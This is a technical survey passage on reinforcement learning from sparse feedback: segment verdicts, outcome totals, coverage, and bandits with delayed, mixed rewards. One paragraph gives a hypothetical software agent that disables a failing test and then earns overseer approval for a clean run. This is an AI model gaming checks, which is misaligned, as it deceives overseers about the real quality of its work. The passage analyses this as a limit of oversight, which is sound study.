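$$\Sigma=\sum_{\text{past segments}}\phi\phi^\top+\alpha\lambda I,\qquad \alpha=e^{Hr_{\max}/m}+e^{-Hr_{\max}/m}+2.$$

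The number α is one divided by the slope of the sigmoid at the largest total a segment can have. It is about 22,000 for the 20-step episode with a single verdict. SegBiTS then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\alpha\nu^2\Sigma^{-1}$ to the estimated rewards, where ν is a confidence radius. It plans with the noisy rewards, runs the resulting policy and collects m new verdicts.

The error in a predicted total is at most about $\sqrt\alpha\,\nu$ times the usual error bar from Σ, and $\sqrt\alpha$ is roughly exp(H r_max / 2m). That factor carries over into the regret, which is of order

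$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m}\right)\times\text{powers of }S,\ A\text{ and }H\times\sqrt K.$$

The values 148, 12 and 2.7 in the table include only the exponential factor. The bound also contains S³A³, which is 64,000 with 10 states and 4 actions, and Du et al. say they did not try to make these powers tight. Taken alone, the drop from 148 to 2.7 would cut the number of episodes needed for a given average loss by a factor of about 3,000, since that number grows with the square of the regret factor. A second version of the algorithm, for unknown dynamics, has a bound with the same exponential term plus a term for learning the dynamics.

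A cleverer algorithm can't remove the exponential. Du et al. prove that for any small constant c₀ there are environments where every algorithm has regret of at least order

$$\exp\!\left(\Big(\tfrac12-c_0\Big)\frac{Hr_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{SAmK}.$$

In their construction, the learner starts in one of several states. The right action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every step until the end, and any other action leads to a state that gives very slightly less. Every episode's total reward is near the top of the range, so no verdict comes from the steep part of the sigmoid. The bound applies only to long runs. With 10 states, 4 actions, one verdict per episode and c₀ = 0.1, it takes effect after about 3.5 million episodes.

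The lower bound also contains a factor of √m, which grows with the number of segments m. In this construction the better policy is slightly better at every step, so more segments split the same advantage into smaller pieces, while each verdict stays about as noisy once the sigmoid is steep. Multiplying the exponential by √m gives 148 for one segment, 17 for two, 6.1 for five, 5.2 for ten and 5.7 for twenty. Cutting an episode that is already out of the flat region may therefore gain nothing, unless the difference the learner is trying to detect is concentrated in one part of the episode.

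### Why the same cuts hardly help with sums

If the overseer gives each segment a noisy sum of its rewards instead of a pass/fail verdict, the number of segments, m, has little effect on the bounds. With known dynamics, Du et al. prove an upper bound of order $SA\sqrt{HK}$ and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, and m appears only inside a logarithm in the leading term.

To see why, suppose one action is better than another by 0.1 per use, and each step's reward has noise of size 1. An episode that uses the better action 20 times has a total that is higher by 2, with noise of about 4.5. If the learner instead sees all 20 rewards and averages them, the difference is 0.1 and the noise is about 0.22, so the ratio of difference to noise is the same. Du et al. describe this in terms of the matrix Σ. More segments give more observations, but each one has smaller visit counts, and the two effects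 cancel when predicting the total of a whole episode. They don't cancel with verdicts, because the information in a thumbs up depends on where the segment lies on the sigmoid.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which seeing only totals added a factor of √H when the dynamics were known, because the two settings make different assumptions about rewards. In the earlier calculation, each time step had its own rewards, so the learner could test an action only once per episode, against the noise of all the other steps. Du et al. assume that an action in a given state is worth the same whenever it happens, so the learner can test it several times in one episode.

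Their algorithm for sums, E-LinUCB, starts by exploring with a mix of policies chosen to measure the least-tested combination of rewards as well as possible. This improves the bound of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H. The exploration adds a term to the bound that doesn't grow with K but contains H⁵, which is 3.2 million for 20 steps, so the leading term is a poor guide for runs with few episodes.

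Liu and colleagues find the same pattern in linear MDPs, where d features per state–action pair replace the list of states. For sums they prove upper and lower bounds that both grow as $d\sqrt{HK}$, so in long runs the number of segments can matter only through logarithms. For verdicts their lower bound is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m}\right)d\sqrt{Km},$$

without the slack c₀, provided that r_max is at least 0.5 and K is large enough.

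### What the experiments confirm

Du et al. tested SegBiTS in a simulated environment with nine states and five actions, over 30,000 episodes of 100 steps. Four states were good (reward 0.5), four were bad (−0.5), and the right action led to a good state 90 per cent of the time. Averaged over 20 runs, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose from 1 to 100. For sum feedback, they tested E-LinUCB with only three states and 1,000 episodes because it is slow to compute. As the number of segments rose, regret stayed almost the same at first and then fell slightly.

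This supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts but can't confirm its size. Going from 20 segments to one raises the factor exp(H r_max / 2m) from 3.5 to about 72 billion. The best policy in this environment earns about 40 per episode and the worst about −40, so regret can't exceed about 80 per episode, and it reaches that limit long before it could grow in proportion to the factor.

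The experiments by Liu and colleagues have the opposite limitation, because saturation in their environment is mild. They used 24 steps and r_max = 0.1, so an episode's total reward is at most 2.4 and it passes at most 92 per cent of the time. The exponential factor is only 3.3 with one verdict per episode and close to 1 with 24. Regret under verdicts also fell substantially with more segments.

### Where to make the cuts

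Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose the number and length of the segments after each episode, before it sees any verdicts. A natural hope is that cutting according to what happened in the episode would make the verdicts more informative. In their bound it doesn't. Up to polynomial factors, the regret grows with the square root of a sum in which a segment of length ℓ contributes

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}.$$

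This is a convex function of ℓ, so for a fixed number of segments the sum is smallest when they are equally long. For the 20-step episode, two segments of ten steps give about 300, while one of fifteen and one of five give about 1,800, nearly all of it from the longer segment. In the experiments with four and with six segments, equal lengths also gave the lowest regret, and a single very long segment was particularly harmful.

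But the formula uses only a segment's length, which limits how large its total reward could be, and the actual total can be much smaller. For example, fifteen steps that alternate between good and bad have a total near zero, so their pass-or-fail score comes from the steep part of the sigmoid. A learner that roughly knows the rewards could in principle choose cuts that keep each segment's total near zero, even if the lengths are very uneven. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from uneven cuts.

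### When the exponential cost goes away

The exponential depends on totals that grow with the length of the episode. If the total instead always lies between −2 and 2, then r_max is 2/H, and the factor for a single verdict is e, or about 2.7, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000. Cutting the episode into segments can reduce that factor to about 1 at best.

The remaining problem is that each step matters very little. In a 100-step episode, a single step can then add at most 0.02, which changes the chance of a pass by at most half a percentage point. Detecting that effect takes about 80,000 runs of each version when the total is near 0, and about 190,000 when it is near 2. Even 100 segments would improve on a single verdict by a factor of only about 2.4. A mistake at one step also does much less harm than before, so it matters less if the learner misses it.

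Whether totals grow in this way depends on the overseer. In the model, 100 fairly good steps are almost certain to pass because the pass mark stays at zero. An overseer who expected more from longer episodes, or from a better learner, would keep the verdicts uncertain and therefore informative. A similar approach works for preferences. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that learn from comparisons between two answers, where the chance of winning is the sigmoid of the difference in reward. If a weak answer is worth 0, answers worth 8 and 10 both beat it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but when those two are compared directly, the better one wins 88 per cent of the time. In earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the range of rewards, and some researchers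 suspected that this was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the comparison model with the latest trained one, which keeps the compared answers close in quality, and prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially.

With a fixed pass mark, the learner can sometimes keep the result uncertain by choosing worse actions. In the 20-step example, an episode with ten good and ten bad steps has a total of 0. Improving one step of that episode by 0.5 becomes detectable after about 130 runs of each version instead of 550,000, but each run gives up 10 points of reward. This is impossible in the lower bound's environment because it has no bad steps. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Learning What to Recommend* that, in one-step problems with yes-or-no rewards, the highest-reward actions may not be the most useful for finding out what to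 recommend in the end.

How a flat sigmoid affects regret depends on whether the learner's goal is to maximize the sum or to pass. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) considers a learner that makes one choice per round and earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Its long-run regret over T rounds is of order $d\sqrt{T/\kappa_*}$, where $\kappa_*$ is one divided by the slope of the sigmoid at the best choice. A flat sigmoid lowers this regret because choices near the best one pass almost equally often. At a total of 10, $\sqrt{\kappa_*}$ is about 148, so regret is divided by the same number that multiplies it when the goal is the sum. The exponential factor in that case arises because the learner wants to tell a total of 9.5 from one of 10, and the overseer's verdicts barely depend on the difference. If the overseer really doesn't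 care about the difference, the learner loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

That reassurance applies to a learner that mostly passes. A learner that nearly always fails gets equally uninformative scores and also loses a lot in every round. The bound in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) has a separate term for this case, which grows only logarithmically with T but is proportional to a constant that can be exponentially large. Abeille and colleagues show that the early phase of frequent failure is short for many sets of choices, though not for the worst ones.

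### When a segment makes no sense on its own

All of this assumes that the overseer judges a short segment as reliably as a long one, apart from the randomness in the sigmoid. But people may need to see what came before. *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark for programs that track human motion, compares an automatic score with people's preferences. The two agree steadily more as the stretch of movement being scored lengthens from one second to five, because short clips can hide slow drift, repeated jitter and a recovery from a stumble.

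If missing context only makes the verdicts noisier, cutting the episode into segments can still reduce the number of runs the learner needs. Suppose half of the verdicts on four-step segments in the earlier example were coin flips. The learner would then need about 1,800 runs of each version instead of 250, which is still fewer than the 3,800 it needs with reliable verdicts on ten-step segments.

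Systematic errors are worse because collecting more verdicts doesn't remove them. Suppose a software agent disables a failing test in its second segment and gets a clean test run in its fourth. An overseer who sees only the fourth segment gives it a thumbs up every time, and each approval raises the learner's confidence that those steps were good. Showing the overseer the earlier segments would help, but the overseer would then need more time to judge each short segment.

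## When is one score per episode far worse than step rewards?

Learning from totals avoids the exponential amount of data that pass-or-fail verdicts require. In the results so far, a learner that sees its own steps needs at most a power of H times more data with totals than with step rewards. But those results assume either a short list of states or rewards that are linear in known features. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) drops both assumptions and still finds that totals require only polynomially more data than step rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which came out a few months later, describes a two-step problem in which totals require exponentially more. The two results are consistent because the polynomial one needs data that cover the relevant states and actions, and the two-step problem has too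 many actions for that.

Both papers scale totals to lie between 0 and 1.

### Learning from a fixed set of scored episodes

Jia and colleagues consider a learner that has n recorded episodes with their exact total rewards and can't collect more. A single policy, the data policy, produced all the episodes. The learner also has a list $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. It picks the candidate whose predicted totals best fit the recorded totals by least squares. It can then write the fitted step rewards into other records and pass those records to any method that expects step rewards.

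A good fit only means that the predicted totals are right for the kind of episode the data policy produces, while the learner wants to judge other policies. How risky this is depends on coverage, which Jia and colleagues measure in two ways. If $d^\pi$ is the probability of something happening under a new policy π, and $d^{\text{data}}$ is its probability under the data policy, then

$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\text{episodes }\tau}\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\text{data}}(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)}.$$

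*Trajectory coverage*, $C_{\text{traj}}$, compares the probabilities of whole episodes under a target policy and the data policy. *State–action coverage*, $C_{\text{sa}}$, compares their probabilities of taking action a in state s at step h. Smaller values mean better coverage. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with one state and two actions, and the data policy chooses each action by flipping a coin. For a policy that always goes left, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is only 2, but $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or about a million. There is about a 1 per cent chance that 10,000 recorded episodes include the all-left episode.

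The main theorem depends only on the smaller number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards predict the value J(π) of every policy π with an error of at most order

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of episodes needed for an error of ε therefore grows like $H^3C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$. Some problems require about $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes even with step rewards, so hiding the step rewards multiplies the number of episodes needed by at most a power of H.

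### Why errors can't hide behind each other

This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel within the recorded episodes, as with the earlier shift (t, −t, t), but might not cancel in an episode produced by a new policy.

Suppose an episode has two steps, with a choice of left or right at each, so the possible episodes are LL, LR, RL and RR. The data contain many examples of LL, LR and RL but none of RR, and the fitted rewards reproduce all the observed totals. If the fitted reward for going left first is 0.3 too high, both second-step rewards must be 0.3 too low, because the totals for LL and LR are correct. The total for RL is also correct, so the reward for going right first must be 0.3 too high. The errors therefore cancel in RR too, and the learner predicts its total correctly without having seen it.

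The proof extends this to random episodes of any length. Among all recorded episodes that pass through some state s, what happens after s is independent of what happened before it, because s contains everything that matters for the future. If the accumulated error before s were +0.3 in some episodes and −0.3 in others, the error after s could not depend on which it was, so it could not consistently cancel it, and the totals would contain errors. So if the error in the totals is small, the error before s must be nearly the same number c(s) on every route to s, and the error after s must be close to −c(s). The error in a single step from s to s′ is then roughly c(s′) − c(s), and these differences cancel along any episode, including one from a different policy.

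States that the data policy rarely visits can be exceptions, but the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. Jia and colleagues call the result the *change of trajectory measure lemma*. If f(τ) is the error in an episode's predicted total, then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2]\ \lesssim\ H^3C_{\text{sa}}\ \mathbb E_{\text{data}}[f(\tau)^2].$$

Small leftover errors can add up over H steps, which gives a factor of H² after squaring. An exceptional state can occur at any of the H steps, which gives the remaining factor of H.

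The earlier example, in which the learner ran {a, b} and {b, c} but never {a, c}, violates the coverage condition. If the second state doesn't record the first action, a policy that sometimes starts with a and sometimes ends with c will also produce {a, c}. If the second state does record the first action, the data contain no instance of c in the state that follows a, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is infinite for any policy that takes c there.

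A polynomial factor can still be large. The constant in the proof is 7,425, so in the coin-flip example the lemma's factor of 7,425 × H³ × 2 is larger than the trajectory coverage $2^H$ until episodes reach 29 steps. At 100 steps, the factor is about 15 billion and the trajectory coverage is about $10^{30}$.

How the learner chooses a policy also affects which policies the data must cover. If it fits one set of rewards and then optimises freely, it may end up with any policy, so the data must cover them all. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic learner, which judges each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

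### When the learner has to collect its own data

A learner that explores has no data policy to rely on. Chen and colleagues replace $C_{\text{sa}}$ with *coverability*,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\ \max_{h,\pi,s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

which is the coverage that the best conceivable dataset would give. Here $\mu_h$ can be any distribution over states and actions at step h. Coverability depends on the dynamics and on the policies under consideration, but not on the rewards. It is never larger than SA, since spreading the data evenly over all pairs achieves that, and it can stay small when the number of states is infinite.

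In each round their algorithm chooses a value function f and a reward function r together, by maximising

$$\lambda f(s_1)\;-\;\text{BellmanError}(f,r)\;-\!\!\sum_{\text{past episodes}}\Big(\sum_{h}r_h(s_h,a_h)-\text{observed total}\Big)^2.$$

The term with λ favours optimistic predictions from the starting state. The Bellman error measures how far f is from satisfying the rule that the value of an action equals its reward plus the value of the next state. The last term penalises rewards that don't reproduce the totals. Then, once for each h from 1 to H, the learner follows the policy that looks best under f for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.

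If d is roughly the number of parameters in the value and reward functions, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best after about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. That is only a factor of about H more than a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The guarantee assumes that the learner's function classes can represent the true rewards, the optimal values and the result of a Bellman update.

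The optimisation generally takes a lot of computation, but it is much easier when the dynamics are deterministic. The reward of a step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the learner can fit a value function directly to the episode totals without a separate reward model. The bound for this simpler algorithm has H⁴ instead of H³.

### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

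It would be simpler to fit the rewards to the totals, treat them as known and then explore with an ordinary algorithm. Chen and colleagues give a tiny example in which this goes wrong forever. The first action makes no difference, and the second is x or y. The learner has two candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | First step | Then x | Then y | Total with x | Total with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
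| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner chooses y, both candidates predict the observed total of 0.39 exactly, so the fitting routine may keep returning the false one. Under the false rewards, y is the better action, so the learner keeps choosing it and loses 0.01 per episode, however long it runs. Its value estimates are still optimistic, but they no longer account for uncertainty about the rewards.

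The joint method avoids this trap. Both candidates fit the data, but the true one predicts 0.40 and the false one only 0.39, so the optimistic learner picks the true one and tries x. The resulting total rules out the false candidate. Value functions that predict more than 0.40 fit neither candidate, and their penalties grow with every episode. The algorithms for short lists of states avoid the same trap by adding an error bar or random noise to the estimated rewards.

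### A hint that disappears from the total

The exponential separation needs only two steps, and the learner knows the dynamics. Its first action is to pick a vector a from a set of N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The next state records the choice, and the second action has no effect. One vector in the set, v, is the hidden target, and the inner product ⟨a, v⟩ measures how close the chosen vector is to it. No two vectors in the set have an inner product above 2/3. The rewards are

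$$r_1=\tfrac13\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23)+\langle a,v\rangle+1\big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big],$$

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is what the learner earns for choices at different distances from the target:

| Closeness ⟨a, v⟩ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
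| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the target itself) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Each step reward tells the learner how warm it is. The second reward is linear in v, so the learner can estimate v by regression from a moderate number of guesses, and finds a policy within ε of the best in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In the total, the two linear parts cancel. Every wrong guess has the same average total of 2/3, and the learner can only test the vectors one by one. (What it observes is a 0 or 1 with this average, so each test takes several episodes.)

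The construction allows about $N = 1.5^{d/2}$ such vectors in d dimensions, which is 25,000 for d = 50 and 640 million for d = 100. Any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best policy therefore needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

This example violates the small-coverability condition. Even the best dataset has to be spread over all N first actions, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least N and the upper bound is exponential too. Coverage is equally bad with step rewards, but the learner doesn't need it then, because each reward has a simple shape that lets the learner generalise from vectors it has tried to those it hasn't. The total reward doesn't have that shape. This can't happen when all step rewards are exactly linear in known features, because if their linear parts cancelled completely, every policy would have the same value and there would be nothing to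 learn. Here the small ReLU bonus remains after the linear parts cancel, and it determines which policy is best.

An exact cancellation is rather contrived. If the second reward offset only 90 per cent of the linear part, the total would keep a slope one-tenth as steep as the first reward's. The learner could follow that slope with roughly 100 times as many episodes, a large increase but not one exponential in d. The example is better read as a warning that a guarantee may not carry over to totals if its proof relies on the simple form of the step rewards.

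### When the steps are unseen as well

Small coverability doesn't help if the learner can't see which states it visited. In a combination lock, for example, one of A actions at each step keeps the episode on track, any other takes it off track permanently, and only an episode that is still on track at the end earns a reward. The lock has two states per step, so coverability is at most 2A. A learner that sees the states can find the right first action in at most A attempts, then the second, and so on. With 10 steps and 4 actions, that takes at most 40 attempts. If the learner sees only the total reward, all of the about one million wrong combinations look the same.

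For this kind of feedback, Zhuo and colleagues prove a regret of roughly

$$(SA)^H\sqrt K,$$

where S is the number of states at each step, and show that for some problems no algorithm can do better than $A^{H/2}\sqrt K$, even with two states per step. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. To test an action at step 8, it acts at random for seven steps, takes the action, continues with the best ending it has found so far, and compares the average totals. The exponential comes largely from the random beginning, which may rarely reach the states that matter. Treating every policy as a separate option would be far worse if there are many states. With 10 steps, 4 actions and 10 states per step, the factor is about $10^{30}$ for that approach and $10^{16}$ for theirs.

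The exponent shrinks when the state can only move in one direction. For example, a seller's limited stock never goes up during an episode. If there are k stock levels and the learner knows which actions are more likely to preserve stock, the regret is roughly $(HA)^k\sqrt K$. With two levels and fifty customers, the exponent is 2 instead of 50. In experiments on a related problem, choosing the best few items from a sequence of random offers, the algorithm performed about as well as a standard method that sees every state and reward.

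### How evidence about an early step fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final verdicts it takes to tell whether one particular step was good. The paper is a preprint, and its model covers factory lines as well as chains of reasoning. It groups detailed states into broader ones, such as "sound" and "broken", and assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Two hypotheses differ only in how step t changes the state. Let Δ² measure how different the resulting states are (the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions). If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, what remains in the verdict is at most

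$$\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2.$$

The number of verdicts needed is at least of order one divided by this, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come. Turned around, n verdicts can only reveal something about steps within about

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

of the end, which Emadi calls the *critical horizon*. With a million verdicts and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

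Suppose the work has a 10 per cent chance of switching between sound and broken at every step, so that η = 0.64, and passes if it is sound at the end. A step that decides whether the work is sound changes the chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points if 20 steps follow. Detecting that change takes about 15,000 runs of each version. If 40 steps follow, the change is 0.013 percentage points and takes about 110 million runs of each version to detect.

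As with the flat sigmoid, though, if only passing matters, getting this step wrong loses almost nothing, and all the steps before it together can't change the result by more than that. This is true only for the current policy. If the agent improves until the chance of a switch is 1 per cent per step, the same early step changes the chance of passing by 45 percentage points, and a few runs are enough to detect it. Learning the late steps first can therefore make the effects of the early ones detectable. For an overseer who objects to the step itself, such as leaking a password, the mistake matters whatever the final result.

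The bound also applies only to tests that use the final verdicts and ignore the states in between. A learner that recognises sound and broken states can learn from the last few steps that sound work passes more often, and then judge an early step by the state it leads to. This requires meeting the same states repeatedly, so it depends on coverage. Emadi places the model outside the setting of Jia and colleagues because the model's coverage gets exponentially worse with H. But the decay doesn't depend on poor coverage, since the two-state example has good coverage if the data include every action often enough, and the evidence in the verdict still fades. Both results hold in that example because Jia and colleagues guarantee only an accurate total, not a correct judgement of every step. The evidence doesn't always fade, however. If every state leads to its own separate successor, η is 1 and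 the bound no longer implies any decay.

Intermediate checks reduce the number of steps between an action and the next evidence about it. For a 100-step process with a critical horizon of 32, three evenly spaced checks leave gaps of 25 steps, which is within the horizon. Checks should be closer together in stages that blur the evidence more. Running many continuations from the same point helps less, because it adds verdicts without making each one more informative. Emadi calculates that if the continuations' results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 of them provide about as much information as five independent ones. This limit applies only if the continuations share something beyond their starting point, so it may not apply when a language model samples each one independently from the same text.

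### Which case a learner is in

For additive scores, the following conditions separate polynomial from exponential cost.

| What the learner has | Cost of seeing only totals |
|---|---|
| Fixed data, visible steps, small $C_{\text{sa}}$ | Polynomial in H |
| Its own exploration, visible steps, small $C_{\text{cov}}$ | Polynomial in H, if it stays uncertain about the rewards while exploring |
| Too many actions to cover, but simple step rewards | Can be exponential in d, unless the total keeps enough of their simple form |
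| Totals only, with the steps unseen | Exponential in H in the worst case, even with few states |

Language models are a difficult case because their state usually includes all the text so far, so two episodes never reach the same state after they diverge. Jia and colleagues note that state–action coverage then essentially becomes trajectory coverage. The harm depends on how far the new policy moves from the one that produced the data. If the new policy is 1 per cent more likely to take each action in some 100-step episode, the whole episode becomes 2.7 times as likely. If each action is 10 per cent more likely, the factor is about 14,000, and if each is twice as likely, it is about $10^{30}$. Making small updates and collecting fresh episodes between them limits this ratio, but doesn't guarantee that the learner ever tries the actions it is missing.

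A software agent can do better if edit sequences that produce the same files count as the same state, provided the grade depends only on the files.

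## What if rewards from different actions arrive late and mixed together?

So far, each score has belonged to one known episode or segment. This isn't the case for a shop that shows one advertisement a day and looks at its daily sales. A customer may buy something a week after seeing an advertisement, when the shop has already shown several others, so the shop can't tell from that day's sales which advertisement worked.

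Theorists study this as a *bandit problem*, which reduces reinforcement learning to one repeated choice. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of N options, called arms, and earns a reward. There are no states, so the best policy is to play the best arm every time. If each reward arrives immediately, the worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2018), Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues add a random delay. If playing an arm in round l generates a reward $R_l$ between 0 and 1, that reward arrives $\tau_l$ rounds later. At the end of round t the learner sees only

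$$X_t=\sum_{l\le t} R_l\,\mathbf 1\{l+\tau_l=t\},$$

the sum of everything that happens to arrive in that round. It knows which arms it played, but not how many rewards are in the sum or which arms they came from.

### Why the learner should switch less often

Suppose a shop's advertisement A brings in 0.6 sales per showing and B brings in 0.5, and each sale happens on the day of the showing or the next day with equal probability. If the shop alternates daily between A and B, average sales are 0.55 on every day after the first, so the shop can't tell from them which advertisement is better. If it instead shows A for 100 days in a row after B, only the first of those days includes sales from B. Expected sales over the block are 0.55 + 99 × 0.6 = 59.95, or 0.5995 per day, very close to A's true value of 0.6.

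(If the shop knew the exact distribution of delays, each day's expected sales would be a known mixture of the two unknown values. It could then switch irregularly and find them by least squares, as with visit counts. Blocks require much less knowledge.)

In general, a block's total is wrong only because it includes some rewards from earlier plays and misses others that arrive after the block ends. Pike-Burke and colleagues show that the expected error in the total is at most the expected delay E[τ], however long the block is, so doubling the block's length halves the upper limit on the expected error in its average.

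Their algorithm, ODAF, works in phases. In each phase it plays every remaining arm in one long block, and then drops any arm whose average is below the best one by more than a tolerance. The tolerance starts at 1/2 and halves after every phase. By the end of phase m, with tolerance $\tilde\Delta$, each remaining arm needs about

$$\frac{\log(T\tilde\Delta^2)}{\tilde\Delta^2}+\frac{m\,\mathbb E[\tau]}{\tilde\Delta}$$

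plays, ignoring constants. The first term is there to average out the noise, and the second to make the leakage from m blocks small compared with the tolerance. An arm that is worse than the best by Δ stays in until the tolerance is about as small as Δ, and each of its plays costs Δ. Multiplying by Δ cancels the denominator of the second term, so the delay costs about $\log(1/\Delta)\,\mathbb E[\tau]$ per arm. The cost of the delay is therefore added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. The total is of order

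$$\sqrt{NT\log N}+N\,\mathbb E[\tau]\log T .$$

With ten arms, a million rounds and an average delay of 50 rounds, the first term is about 4,800 and the second about 6,900. If the delay also has a known upper limit, here at most a few hundred rounds, the second term loses its logarithmic factor and drops to 500. When every block is longer than the longest delay, rewards from earlier blocks can come only from the arm played just before. That arm survived the last round of eliminations, so it is probably about as good as the current one, and its late rewards nearly make up for the current arm's rewards that arrive after the block ends. To get the same effect between phases, ODAF plays a surviving arm for a while and discards those observations.

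When an algorithm is told which arm produced each delayed reward, the delays also add about N E[τ] to the regret, but the algorithm doesn't need to know anything about them in advance. A learner with mixed rewards needs to know at least the expected delay or an upper bound on it. It can also use the variance of the delay instead of a cap, which adds N times the variance to the regret. In simulations with two arms worth 0.5 and 0.6 and exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 50, and so a variance of 2,500, the version of ODAF that uses the variance had only just dropped the worse arm after 250,000 rounds. Across the delay distributions that Pike-Burke and colleagues tried, the regret settled at a constant multiple of the regret of an algorithm that is told which arm produced each reward.

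A single delay per reward doesn't fit a medicine that helps a little every day for a week. In *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019), Garg and Akash let each reward arrive in pieces, spread in any pattern over the current round and up to D later ones. The total reward is still random with a fixed average for each arm. Blocks work here too if the learner knows D, but the extra regret depends on their length. It is of order $N(D+1)\sqrt{T/\log T}$ with fixed blocks of about $\sqrt{T/\log T}$ rounds, and of order $N(D+1)\log T$ with the elimination method, whose blocks grow. For ten arms, D = 9 and a million rounds, these expressions come to about 27,000 and 1,400. The fixed-block method has to play even an obviously bad arm for a whole long block, while elimination uses long blocks only for arms that are hard to tell apart.

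### When the losses can change

In *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2022), Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues drop the assumption of fixed averages. An adversary chooses the loss of every arm in every round before the game starts, and also how each loss spreads over the current round and the next D. If $\ell_t^{(s)}(i)$ is the part of the loss from playing arm i in round t that arrives s rounds later, and $I_t$ is the arm played in round t, the learner sees

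$$\sum_{s=0}^{D}\ell_{t-s}^{(s)}(I_{t-s}).$$

Their solution is a wrapper that lets a standard bandit algorithm work with this feedback. The algorithm picks an arm, and the wrapper plays it for a block of at least 2D + 1 rounds. After the first D rounds, any remaining loss from the previous arm has arrived. The wrapper adds up what it observes in the last D + 1 rounds of the block, divides by 2D + 1, and gives the result to the algorithm as the arm's loss.

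The divisor matters because the standard algorithm requires losses between 0 and 1. A single observation can be as large as D + 1 if pieces from many plays arrive together, but dividing every observation by D + 1 would reduce accuracy. The pieces that arrive in D + 1 consecutive rounds come from at most 2D + 1 plays, and no play has a total loss above 1. They therefore sum to at most 2D + 1, so the average observation over those rounds is always below 2.

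The wrapper also makes the length of each block random. With fixed lengths, an adversary could put heavy losses into the first D rounds of every block, where the wrapper ignores the feedback. An adversary that has to plan ahead can't do this with random lengths, because it doesn't know where the blocks will start. For D = 9, blocks last at least 19 rounds and about 50 on average.

With a suitable standard algorithm, the regret is of order

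$$\sqrt{(D+1)NT},$$

and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. (An earlier version of the paper, from 2018, had two mistakes in its proofs, which the 2022 version corrects with a different wrapper.) If each delayed loss names its arm, the best rate is about $\sqrt{(N+D)T}$. The table gives the number that multiplies $\sqrt T$ in each case, ignoring constants and logarithms, and how many times more rounds the learner needs to reach the same average regret when the losses are mixed.

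| Arms N | Longest delay D | No delay | Delayed, arm named | Delayed and mixed | Extra rounds from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 9 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10 | 5.3 times |
| 10 | 99 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 9.2 times |
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 14 | 100 | 50 times |

The constant in the proof is 28, so for ten arms and D = 9 the guarantee says nothing useful until about 78,000 rounds.

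The environment behind the lower bound shows why the delay now multiplies the regret. The adversary divides time into stretches of D + 1 rounds, keeps each arm's loss constant within a stretch, and delivers all the losses in the last round. The learner therefore gets one number per stretch, which can be as large as D + 1, much like a learner that gets one total per episode of D + 1 steps. If each loss were labeled with its arm, the learner could try several arms within a stretch and learn each one's loss.

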